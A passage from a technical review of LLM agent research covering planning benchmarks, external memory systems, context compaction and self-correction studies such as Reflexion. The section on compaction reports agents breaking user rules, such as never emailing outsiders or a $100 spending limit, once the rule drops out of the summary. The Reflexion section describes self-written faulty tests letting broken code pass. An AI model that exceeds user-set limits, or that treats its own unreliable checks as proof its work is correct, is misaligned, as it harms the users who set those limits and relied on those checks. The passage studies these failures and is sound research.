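With Gemini 1.5 Flash, this method solved 95.6% of the validation requests, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the rest. Together, the two models solved 999 of the 1,000 test requests. Neither model had any extra training.

| Method, on the 180 validation requests | Who gathers the information | What checks the drafts | Final pass rate |
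|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4-Turbo | Agent | Nothing | 0.6% |
| One attempt, o1-preview | Harness | Nothing | 11.7% |
| LLM-Modulo, GPT-4o | Harness | Programs, up to 10 rounds | 23.9% |
| Up to 800 separate drafts, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Harness | A program that accepts or rejects | 55.6% |
| Mind Evolution, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | Harness | A program that also explains faults | 100% |
| Behavior Forest | Agent | Checks on each part and on the shared budget | 91.7% |

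Removing the written feedback from a slightly simpler version of Mind Evolution cut the pass rate from 91.1% to 76.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that separate drafts did badly because the model never learned the unstated commonsense rules, which the feedback reveals. The 100% result shows that a model can find a valid plan when a program can recognise one and identify what is wrong with the others, but most real travellers have no such program. The search with Flash also averaged 174 model calls and cost about 29 cents per request, compared with a tenth of a cent for one attempt.

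Yuan and colleagues' Behavior Forest has the best score in the table among agents that must gather their own information. It plans transport, accommodation, meals and attractions separately, so that the model handles fewer constraints at once. The harness then checks whether the combined plan fits the budget. If it doesn't, the harness records the failed combination and requests new proposals. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% with GPT-4o, using up to eight rounds of refinement after the first plan.

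Another approach uses a solver to do the combining. A solver is a conventional program that searches for values satisfying a set of formal constraints, so the language model only has to translate the request into those constraints. Yuan and colleagues got 85% with such a system. The solver handles the arithmetic reliably, but if the translation leaves out "no flights", the plan may satisfy every constraint the solver was given and still include a flight.

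*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder requirement that these checks miss. Itineraries must also suit a kind of traveller, such as an elderly person or a family with children, but the request doesn't spell out what they need. Of the 15 models tested, the best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median model for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 met the unstated needs on only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed every other kind of check on at least 86.7% of the tasks where that check applied. The benchmark judges unstated needs by its own list of facilities for each kind of traveller, so a sensible plan may sometimes fail because it lacks an item on the list.

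### The dispute over whether language models can plan

LLM-Modulo is based on the view that language models can't plan. The view's best-known proponent is Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that these models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

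One of their arguments is that a model takes the same time to produce its next token whether the problem is easy or very hard, so it can't be working through the hard ones. They compare the model to a huge, unreliable memory that supplies plausible plans.

Kambhampati and colleagues draw their experimental evidence from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of puzzles with formal rules. In one of these, Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems. When they replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, it solved 4%. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because the puzzle's logic is the same. They concluded that the model was retrieving plans that resembled the problem instead of working them out.

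They also suggest that models had seemed able to plan because models know what usually goes into a plan, which is different from arranging the steps so that they don't interfere with one another. A model can write a convincing wedding plan whose conflicts go unnoticed unless someone tries to carry it out. The $830 trip has the same fault. They also claim that models are no better at checking plans than at writing them, and the evidence on self-correction is directly relevant to that claim.

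They conclude that models should propose plans and sound external programs should judge them. This also worked on the puzzles. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan-checking program raised performance to 82% on Blocksworld and to 70% on Logistics, a set of delivery problems.

Kambhampati's own group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 soon after its release and found a very large improvement on PlanBench, though o1 was still far from solving all of it (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*). In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash on its own averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including two with disguised names. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but it solved every problem in three of the four sets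 when a surrounding system turned the task into formal planning code.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare planning programs. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, but some of the new ones had 477 and needed plans of more than a thousand steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

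| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have memorised the puzzles, since in its written reasoning it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were random.

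These results make several of the 2024 claims out of date. The best models can write long, valid plans on their own, and disguising the names no longer makes them fail. Kambhampati and colleagues had found that the choice of model made little difference, but scores in this test range from zero for GPT-3.5 to 245. The argument about computation is also weaker, because a reasoning model can write more tokens on a harder problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when the names were random. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that step-by-step prompts and training change the original task, which is true but matters little to someone who only needs a working plan.

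*SokoBench* (2026) still describes models' planning as limited, especially on long and complex problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also weaker in some areas than its total suggests. It solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the best conventional planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one. Conventional planners also use far less computing power.

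The argument for an outside verifier has held up best. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solutions are the plans that remained after the checking program rejected the invalid ones, and an agent without such a program would have acted on some of those invalid plans. Corrêa and colleagues themselves recommend combining language models with conventional planners. This is easiest in a puzzle, where all the rules and facts are given. A travel-planning agent has to search for the facts and may never learn some of the rules, and even a correct plan can go wrong when the agent carries it out.

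## MemGPT and Voyager: memory kept outside the model

Two systems from 2023 keep an agent's memory outside the model in different ways. MemGPT gives the model functions for moving text between its context and a database. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, saves programs that worked so it can run them again. Later systems save written lessons from past runs. All of these let an agent improve while its weights stay fixed, but they can also preserve a mistake that would otherwise disappear when the run ends.

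### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the context

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that a computer seems to have more memory than it does. The context window corresponds to the fast memory and holds fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages and function results. Outside the window, one database keeps every message and another keeps documents and longer notes.

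When the prompt fills about 70% of the window, the harness adds a warning, and the model can save anything important. At 100%, the harness removes old messages, typically half a window's worth, and summarizes them together with the previous summary. An error in one summary can therefore pass into all later ones. But the original messages stay in the database, so the model can still look up what a summary left out.

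To retrieve something, the model calls a search function, which returns one page of results at a time. The call can also make the harness run the model again immediately, so that it can do several searches in a row. To update a fact, the model rewrites its notes. If the host of the dinner says that Priya has the nut allergy and Tom doesn't, the model can replace Tom's name with Priya's. The harness checks that the function call is valid, but it can't check that the new note is true.

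Packer and colleagues tested recall with questions about five earlier chat sessions. MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.1% to 92.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 38.7% to 66.9%, but the models without MemGPT received only a summary of the sessions. Five sessions of about a dozen messages each would probably have fitted into GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens, so supplying the whole history might have worked as well.

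Another test required chained lookups, in which the value stored under one key was the next key. GPT-4 alone scored zero by the third level of nesting, while GPT-4 with MemGPT succeeded at every level. GPT-4 Turbo with MemGPT began to fail at the second level because it stopped searching too soon. In document searches, MemGPT also often stopped before reaching the last page of results, although the right document often came after the first dozen.

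### Voyager: saving programs that worked

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) connects GPT-4 to Minecraft through a programming interface. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's progress, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. The harness runs the program in the game and adds any errors and game messages to the next prompt. A separate GPT-4 call acts as a critic, using the agent's state in the game, including its inventory, to judge whether the program achieved the task. If it did, the harness saves the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager tries a different task.

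The harness indexes each program by an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, the harness finds the five closest programs and includes them in the prompt. New programs can call old ones, so a program for making a shovel can use one for making sticks. Any flaw in the stick program then affects the shovel program too.

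| | MemGPT | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The harness saves every message, and the model saves notes it considers important | The harness saves a program after the critic approves the result |
| Retrieve | The model decides when to search and when to stop | The harness supplies the five closest programs |
| Use | The model reads the text in its context | New code calls the saved program |
| Update | The model edits its notes | The model writes new programs on top of old ones |

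Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, though it did so in only one of three runs. The researchers had to adapt the other methods, including ReAct, from text-based tasks to the game, which probably put those methods at a disadvantage.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off late in the run. In a new world with four unfamiliar tasks, Voyager needed 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. It still succeeded in 11 of 12 trials without the library, so the saved programs mainly made it faster.

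The 73% drop overstates how much checking contributed to the memory itself, because the critic also decided when to retry a task and when to move on. The critic once failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. That kind of mistake only makes the agent repeat the task, but if the critic approves a program that didn't work, the program enters the library.

### Saving lessons as text

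Many tasks can't be turned into a reusable program, so newer systems save advice. Reflexion, another 2023 method, keeps an agent's written criticism of a failed attempt for its next try. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to lessons that carry over between tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, without access to the correct answer. The system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and gives each lesson a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. For each new task, the harness adds the lessons from the most similar past tasks to the agent's instructions.

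On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping sites, forums and other websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Running each task five times and comparing the runs before writing the lessons added two or three more points.

As lessons accumulate, the harness has to organize them, and letting a model rewrite the whole collection is risky. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments. An agent using an earlier method had built up a memory of 18,282 tokens and was scoring 66.7% accuracy. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory.

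Their method, ACE, keeps a list of separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. The model attempts a task, extracts lessons from the attempt, and proposes changes to the list. Ordinary code makes the changes and removes near-duplicates, so one bad rewrite can't erase everything else. ACE improved results on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over other methods. Using the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, it matched the GPT-4.1-based system that led AppWorld's public ranking.

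*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the agent revise the procedure it uses to build its context. This method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many trial runs. "Training" here means practice on example tasks, which changes only the text.

### How a stored error spreads

A memory of past runs helps agents because they imitate what they retrieve, but this imitation can also do harm. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error. If the harness then saved the new run too, the agent had two bad examples to draw on in later tasks.

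*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which a stored error affects what the agent does, from reproduction, in which the agent writes that effect into a new lesson. Deleting the original record may then not be enough, because the new lesson contains the error in different words.

Xiong and colleagues measured the damage with three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one predicted the path a car should take, and one classified attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and worked on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for saving its runs.

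| What the harness saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every run gave worse results than saving nothing, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. To see how much of this came from stored errors, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version whose saved outputs were replaced with correct ones. The gap between the two grew over time when the harness saved every run or the runs a model approved, but closed when it saved only runs close to the correct path.

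### Is a checked memory safer?

These experiments are the most direct test of the claim that memories checked against the outside world are safer than unchecked ones. The claim holds for all three agents when the check is reliable, but the reliable check used the correct answers, which a working agent seldom has. Relying on a model's approval instead nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records compared with saving nothing, but made the driving agent worse.

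An unreliable check can also remove good memories. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that had led to poor results when retrieved. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged the results against correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when they used a model as the judge.

ReasoningBank is evidence that unchecked lessons can still be useful. A model labeled the runs as successes or failures with no outside check, yet the lessons helped all three models. Perhaps general advice, such as to look at every page of results, is less dangerous than a complete past run because it contains no answer for the agent to copy.

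Voyager uses a model as a critic to check whether a program worked. The critic sees the agent's actual inventory, so a program can't pass just by printing that it has made a shovel, but the verdict is still a model's judgement. Saved programs are also tested each time the agent reuses them, because the game returns an error if a program calls for a missing item. Written lessons don't get this test. If a note wrongly says that a restaurant's prices include service, nothing in the loop will reveal the error before the bill arrives.

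An item that passes a check when the harness saves it may still not suit a later task. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that a stored item can pass a test for corrupted data and still be false, because the test doesn't cover the item's source or meaning. Facts that can change, such as opening hours, need to be checked again when the agent uses them.

### Memories that are missed or out of date

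A correct memory is no help if the search doesn't find it. For example, an agent may have a note that Tom carries an adrenaline pen. The note should affect which restaurant the agent chooses, but a search for "restaurants near the station" may rank it too low to reach the context. MemGPT lets the model run its own searches, but this helps only if the model detects that something is missing.

Sometimes the search succeeds but returns an old fact. If the host raised the budget from £30 to £40 a head last month, both figures may be in the database, and nothing about the older note marks it as obsolete. MemoryAgentBench, which *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced, tests for this by feeding agents information gradually over many turns. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) lists the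 four abilities it covers:

- finding facts in a long history and combining them
- learning new tasks during use
- understanding long stretches of text
- selective forgetting, meaning replacing a fact when a newer one contradicts it

The original tests covered systems that kept everything in context, systems that searched a database, and agents with more elaborate memories. None mastered all four abilities.

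An agent can score well on recall and still fail to act on what it remembers. *MemoryArena* (2026) therefore uses linked tasks, in which the agent needs information from earlier sessions to complete later tasks.

A smaller memory can work better. When Xiong and colleagues removed both rarely used and unhelpful records from the hospital agent's memory, judging them by the correct answers, the agent ended with 248 records instead of 1,012, and its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%.

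### Rules that a summary leaves out

Compaction creates a different kind of memory, since the summary becomes the agent's main record of its own run. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive compaction. In one scenario, a user tells an agent never to email anyone outside the company. After the agent has worked on other things and the harness has summarised the history, the user asks it to email an external lawyer.

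Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models. No model broke the rule while it was fully visible. After one round of compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

The agents failed because the rule was missing from the summary. In 81 episodes that three other models reviewed, the agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 40% of those that had dropped out. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when Chen deliberately removed it from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back. The model also never broke the rule in a long history without compaction, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

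GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because it wrote better summaries. In a separate comparison, it broke rules in 7% of trials when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

Compaction increased violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models often refuse to break these norms even without a rule in the context. Violations rose further with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

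Chen made the summaries deliberately short, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The losses affected only rules in user messages, saved memories and tool results, not rules in the system message, which many harnesses keep out of compaction.

A simple remedy, which Chen calls pinning, is for the harness to store the rule separately and reinsert it word for word after each compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions. However, a person or program must first recognise the rule, and pinning can't protect a constraint that the user only implied.

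### How much compression costs

Some compression loses very little. In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) improved the instructions for writing summaries. They ran the same tasks with and without compression and picked out those that succeeded only with the full history. A model then compared the two versions, identified what the summary had lost, and revised the instructions. The revision cost less than $2 per benchmark, not counting the practice runs.

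ACON cut the largest context an agent needed by 26% to 54%, and agents succeeded more often with it than with other compression methods. Compared with keeping the full history, the results were mixed. The table gives the better of ACON's two versions for summarising history, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Benchmark | Full history | Ordinary summaries | ACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, all tasks | 56.0% | 43.5% | 56.5% |
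| AppWorld, easy tasks | 80.7% | 66.7% | 86.0% |
| AppWorld, hard tasks | 39.7% | 23.8% | 30.2% |
| OfficeBench (documents, email and spreadsheets) | 76.8% | 71.6% | 74.7% |

Compression improved results on AppWorld's easier tasks but worsened them on hard tasks, which tend to be longer, and the average hides this loss. A much smaller agent, Qwen3-14B, improved more, from 25.6% to 33.9% on AppWorld, probably because compression left it less irrelevant text to deal with. But Kang and colleagues had trained that agent on GPT-4.1's runs, so its result isn't training-free.

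ACON did badly in a later test with newer models. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M3 solved 85.7% of AppWorld tasks with its full history, 71.4% with one ordinary summary prompt, and about 62% with ACON's instructions. ACON's instructions may have been too specific to GPT-4.1.

Min and colleagues' own method, TRACE, compares summaries by restoring the agent to the same point and running a few steps with each. It picks the summary that leads to fewer blocked or repeated actions, and uses these comparisons to rewrite the summary prompt. TRACE scored 77.1% with MiniMax-M3. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, the same prompt scored 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% for the full history.

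Min and colleagues found that after compaction, AppWorld agents also lost track of where they were in a task. Lost facts alone don't explain the damage, because these agents can look up any fact again. They made more invalid calls, repeated more earlier calls, and had trouble recognising that they had finished. When a run was about to end, agents working from a very short summary stopped in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents with the full history.

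Min and colleagues suggest that summaries may omit information or distort the agent's progress, or that agents may use the retained information poorly. Their experiments don't separate these causes. Distorted progress is especially hard to detect. For example, if a request to reserve a table times out without confirmation but the summary records the table as reserved, the agent no longer has the timeout in its context and has no reason to check. TRACE could miss this error too, because an agent that wrongly treats a step as finished may continue without any blocked or repeated actions. The progress files that coding agents leave for their next session carry the same risk. A harness could reduce it by requiring evidence for every completed item, such as a reservation number, and listing anything without evidence as unconfirmed.

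## Reflexion: written self-criticism, and when self-correction fails

Reflexion makes an agent write down why an attempt failed and read that note before it tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reported large gains on programming, household tasks and question answering without changing any weights. Later experiments showed that such gains depend heavily on a reliable signal that the attempt failed. Without one, models that reviewed their own answers often made them worse, and agents in 2026 still miss many of their own mistakes.

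### The loop

Reflexion has three roles, and one language model can play all of them with different prompts. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and the self-reflection model explains the failure.

```
notes = []
repeat until attempts run out:
    trajectory = actor(task, notes)
    score = evaluator(trajectory)
    if score is a pass:
        return result
    notes = notes + reflect(trajectory, score, notes)
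    keep only the latest 1 to 3 notes
    reset the environment
```

The score may be only "fail", so the reflection has to identify which step caused the failure and what to do instead. For the household game ALFWorld, the actor was a ReAct agent. In one run, it had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The explanation in its reflection was mostly wrong. It attributed the failure to the order of the search and advised finding the lamp before the mug. But it also included the one fact the agent needed, that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug first again, and switched on the lamp.

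The evaluator differed from task to task. In ALFWorld, the game signalled when the task was complete, and a rule triggered a reflection if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests, each of which ran the code on one input and compared the result with an expected value.

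### A useful lesson and a false one

Suppose the agent has to write a function that splits a restaurant bill, in pence, into whole-number shares. The shares must add up to the bill and differ by at most a penny, with the larger shares first. The table shows two invented runs, each with one test that the model itself wrote.

| | Useful lesson | False lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Rounds every share down | Correct |
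| Model's test | 100 pence among 3 gives 34, 33, 33 | 200 pence among 3 gives 67, 67, 67 |
| Result | 33, 33, 33, so the test fails | 67, 67, 66, so the test fails |
| Stored reflection | Rounding down loses the remainder; give the first guests an extra penny until it is used up | The last share is too small; round every share to the nearest penny |
| Second attempt | 34, 33, 33, so the test passes | 67, 67, 67, so the test passes |
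| Outcome | Correct code | Guests pay 201 pence for a 200-pence bill |

In the run with the false lesson, correct code failed a faulty test. The model stored a wrong diagnosis and followed it, and the resulting broken code passed the same test. With a correct test, a wrong diagnosis would have done less harm, because the next attempt would have failed too and the model could have tried another explanation.

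Faulty tests were common in the original experiments. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 40% of the solutions that failed the model's tests were correct. Shinn and colleagues considered this less harmful than wrong code passing, because the model may recognise the bad test and leave the code alone. If wrong code passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it. Code that passed the model's tests was wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, another set of Python problems.

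### What Reflexion achieved in 2023

| Benchmark | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| HotpotQA, ReAct with GPT-4, 100 questions | 39% | 51% |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, repeated attempts | about 75% | 97% |

These scores are dated, because GPT-4 wrote the code and the ALFWorld agent used the even older GPT-3. The loss on MBPP is consistent with the fact that wrong code often passed the tests the model wrote for that benchmark.

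Reflexion also failed to help on WebShop, the simulated shop from the ReAct experiments. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't useful. They concluded that the task needed more varied searches than the agent would try. An agent can know that it bought the wrong product without knowing which search would have found the right one.

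Reflexion also reports results on the 50 Rust problems with parts of the system removed. With tests but no written reflection, the agent scored 60%, the same as the model's first attempt. With reflection but no tests, it scored 52%, because it couldn't tell when its code was right and kept editing it. With both, it scored 68%. The last two scores each differ from the first attempt by only four problems, but larger experiments also found that reviewing without a reliable signal does harm.

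The reflections helped when the feedback signal was good. On HotpotQA, retrying alone solved none of the questions the agents had first failed. When the agent was given the relevant passages, reflection added eight points beyond the gain from seeing its previous attempt.

### Self-Refine and CRITIC

In Self-Refine, also from 2023, one model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it without any outside information. This is called intrinsic self-correction. CRITIC gives the model tools, such as a Python interpreter to check arithmetic and a web search to check facts, so that its criticism can draw on external feedback. With Self-Refine, the model would reread the bill-splitting function, whereas with CRITIC it could run the function on 100 pence and find that a penny was missing.

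In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024. They found that self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, but found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks through prompts alone. Without its tools, CRITIC also failed to improve answers to maths and factual questions. Models could usually fix an error once they had reliable feedback, so the main obstacle was finding the error.

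Some earlier successes of self-correction came from weak first prompts. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review prompt clearly asked for all of them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and the review raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% in one call, and adding Self-Refine's review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

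Kamoi and colleagues identified exceptions in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately. A restaurant agent could also check each dish on a shortlist for nuts if it had the ingredient lists.

### Who decides when to stop

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and HotpotQA without access to Wikipedia. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and stopped when they matched. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

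| Model and benchmark | First answer | Correct answer decides when to stop | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

When an experiment uses the correct answer to decide when to stop, the model never reviews an answer that is already right, so its score can't fall. Even random guessing would look like self-correction. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a program that guessed at random among the untried ones would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two rounds and reach about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table. Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment used the same stopping rule. When Huang and colleagues removed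 it, the models also reviewed their correct answers and changed too many of them.

The prompts explain part of the drop in accuracy. One told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. With a more neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a difference of one question in 200 on each. The results are stronger evidence that reviewing their answers didn't help these models than that it always does serious harm.

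### When a review is worth doing

Suppose a share a of the first answers is correct. The reviewer repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

so the review helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than a·s, meaning that it repairs more answers than it spoils.

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first and 178 after two rounds of review. It spoiled 13 more answers than it fixed. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so even if GPT-4 had fixed all nine, its score would have improved only if it spoiled no more than eight of the other 191.

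The more accurate a model's first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers a reviewer can spoil before review does more harm than good. If a model starts at 50% accuracy, a reviewer that fixes half of the wrong answers improves accuracy only if it spoils fewer than half of the right ones. At 80% accuracy the limit is 12.5%, and at 95.5% it is about 2.4%. A review step that helped a weak model may therefore hurt a stronger one, unless the stronger model is also better at leaving right answers unchanged.

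A fair test must also account for the extra model calls. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model scored 83.0% with the same number of answers.

### Models as their own verifiers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured these errors directly. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. The other two were Blocksworld and a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. Either GPT-4 or a conventional program checked each answer, for up to 15 rounds.

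| Problems solved | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports the first error | Program checks 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that weren't in the graph. A self-checking loop with GPT-4 as the checker rejects nearly every correct answer and continues until it runs out of rounds. On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-checking raised its score.

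Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and using a reliable program to recognise a correct one, rather than from the content of the criticism. The table supports this for three of the four problem types. On Blocksworld, though, the model scored 87% when told its first error, well above the 68% from separate attempts. Written feedback also helped Mind Evolution on TravelPlanner.

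### Does this still hold for reasoning models?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered first and reviewed the answer in a later call. Reasoning models often check and revise their work before answering, within a single output, because their training rewarded outputs that ended in a correct answer. This is consistent with the earlier review, in which Kamoi and colleagues found that training on large amounts of data could produce self-correction where prompts couldn't.

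Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models without this training lack the ability to correct themselves or just don't use it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

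Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot, meaning the relative drop in correction rate when an error is in the model's own reply instead of a user's message, averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in users' messages would correct about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to on their own.

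A likely reason is the training data. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while typical examples in two large collections of reasoning-model outputs contained 30 and 170. Several reasoning models also began their response to an inserted error with such a word.

But inserted errors can be easier to spot than a model's real ones. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, and prompting them to look again doesn't give them that knowledge.

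The broad 2023 claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date for self-contained problems, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning results also suggest. These experiments don't show whether a reasoning model would gain from a further review after its final answer. An agent also has to notice false facts in its history, and Kraishan found that reasoning models were slightly worse at noticing faulty tool results.

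### Whether agents notice and recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs on software repairs, computer tasks in a terminal, and biological data analysis. The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Two people independently marked each run's first mistake, and a third settled disagreements. Other models then judged whether the agent's later reasoning acknowledged the mistake.

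After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never noticed the mistake, and when they did, it was usually because the environment had returned an error. When nothing had visibly failed, they noticed it in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues treat these rates as signs of a pattern because they come from smaller samples than the study's main results. Their account also leaves out the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no single decisive mistake.

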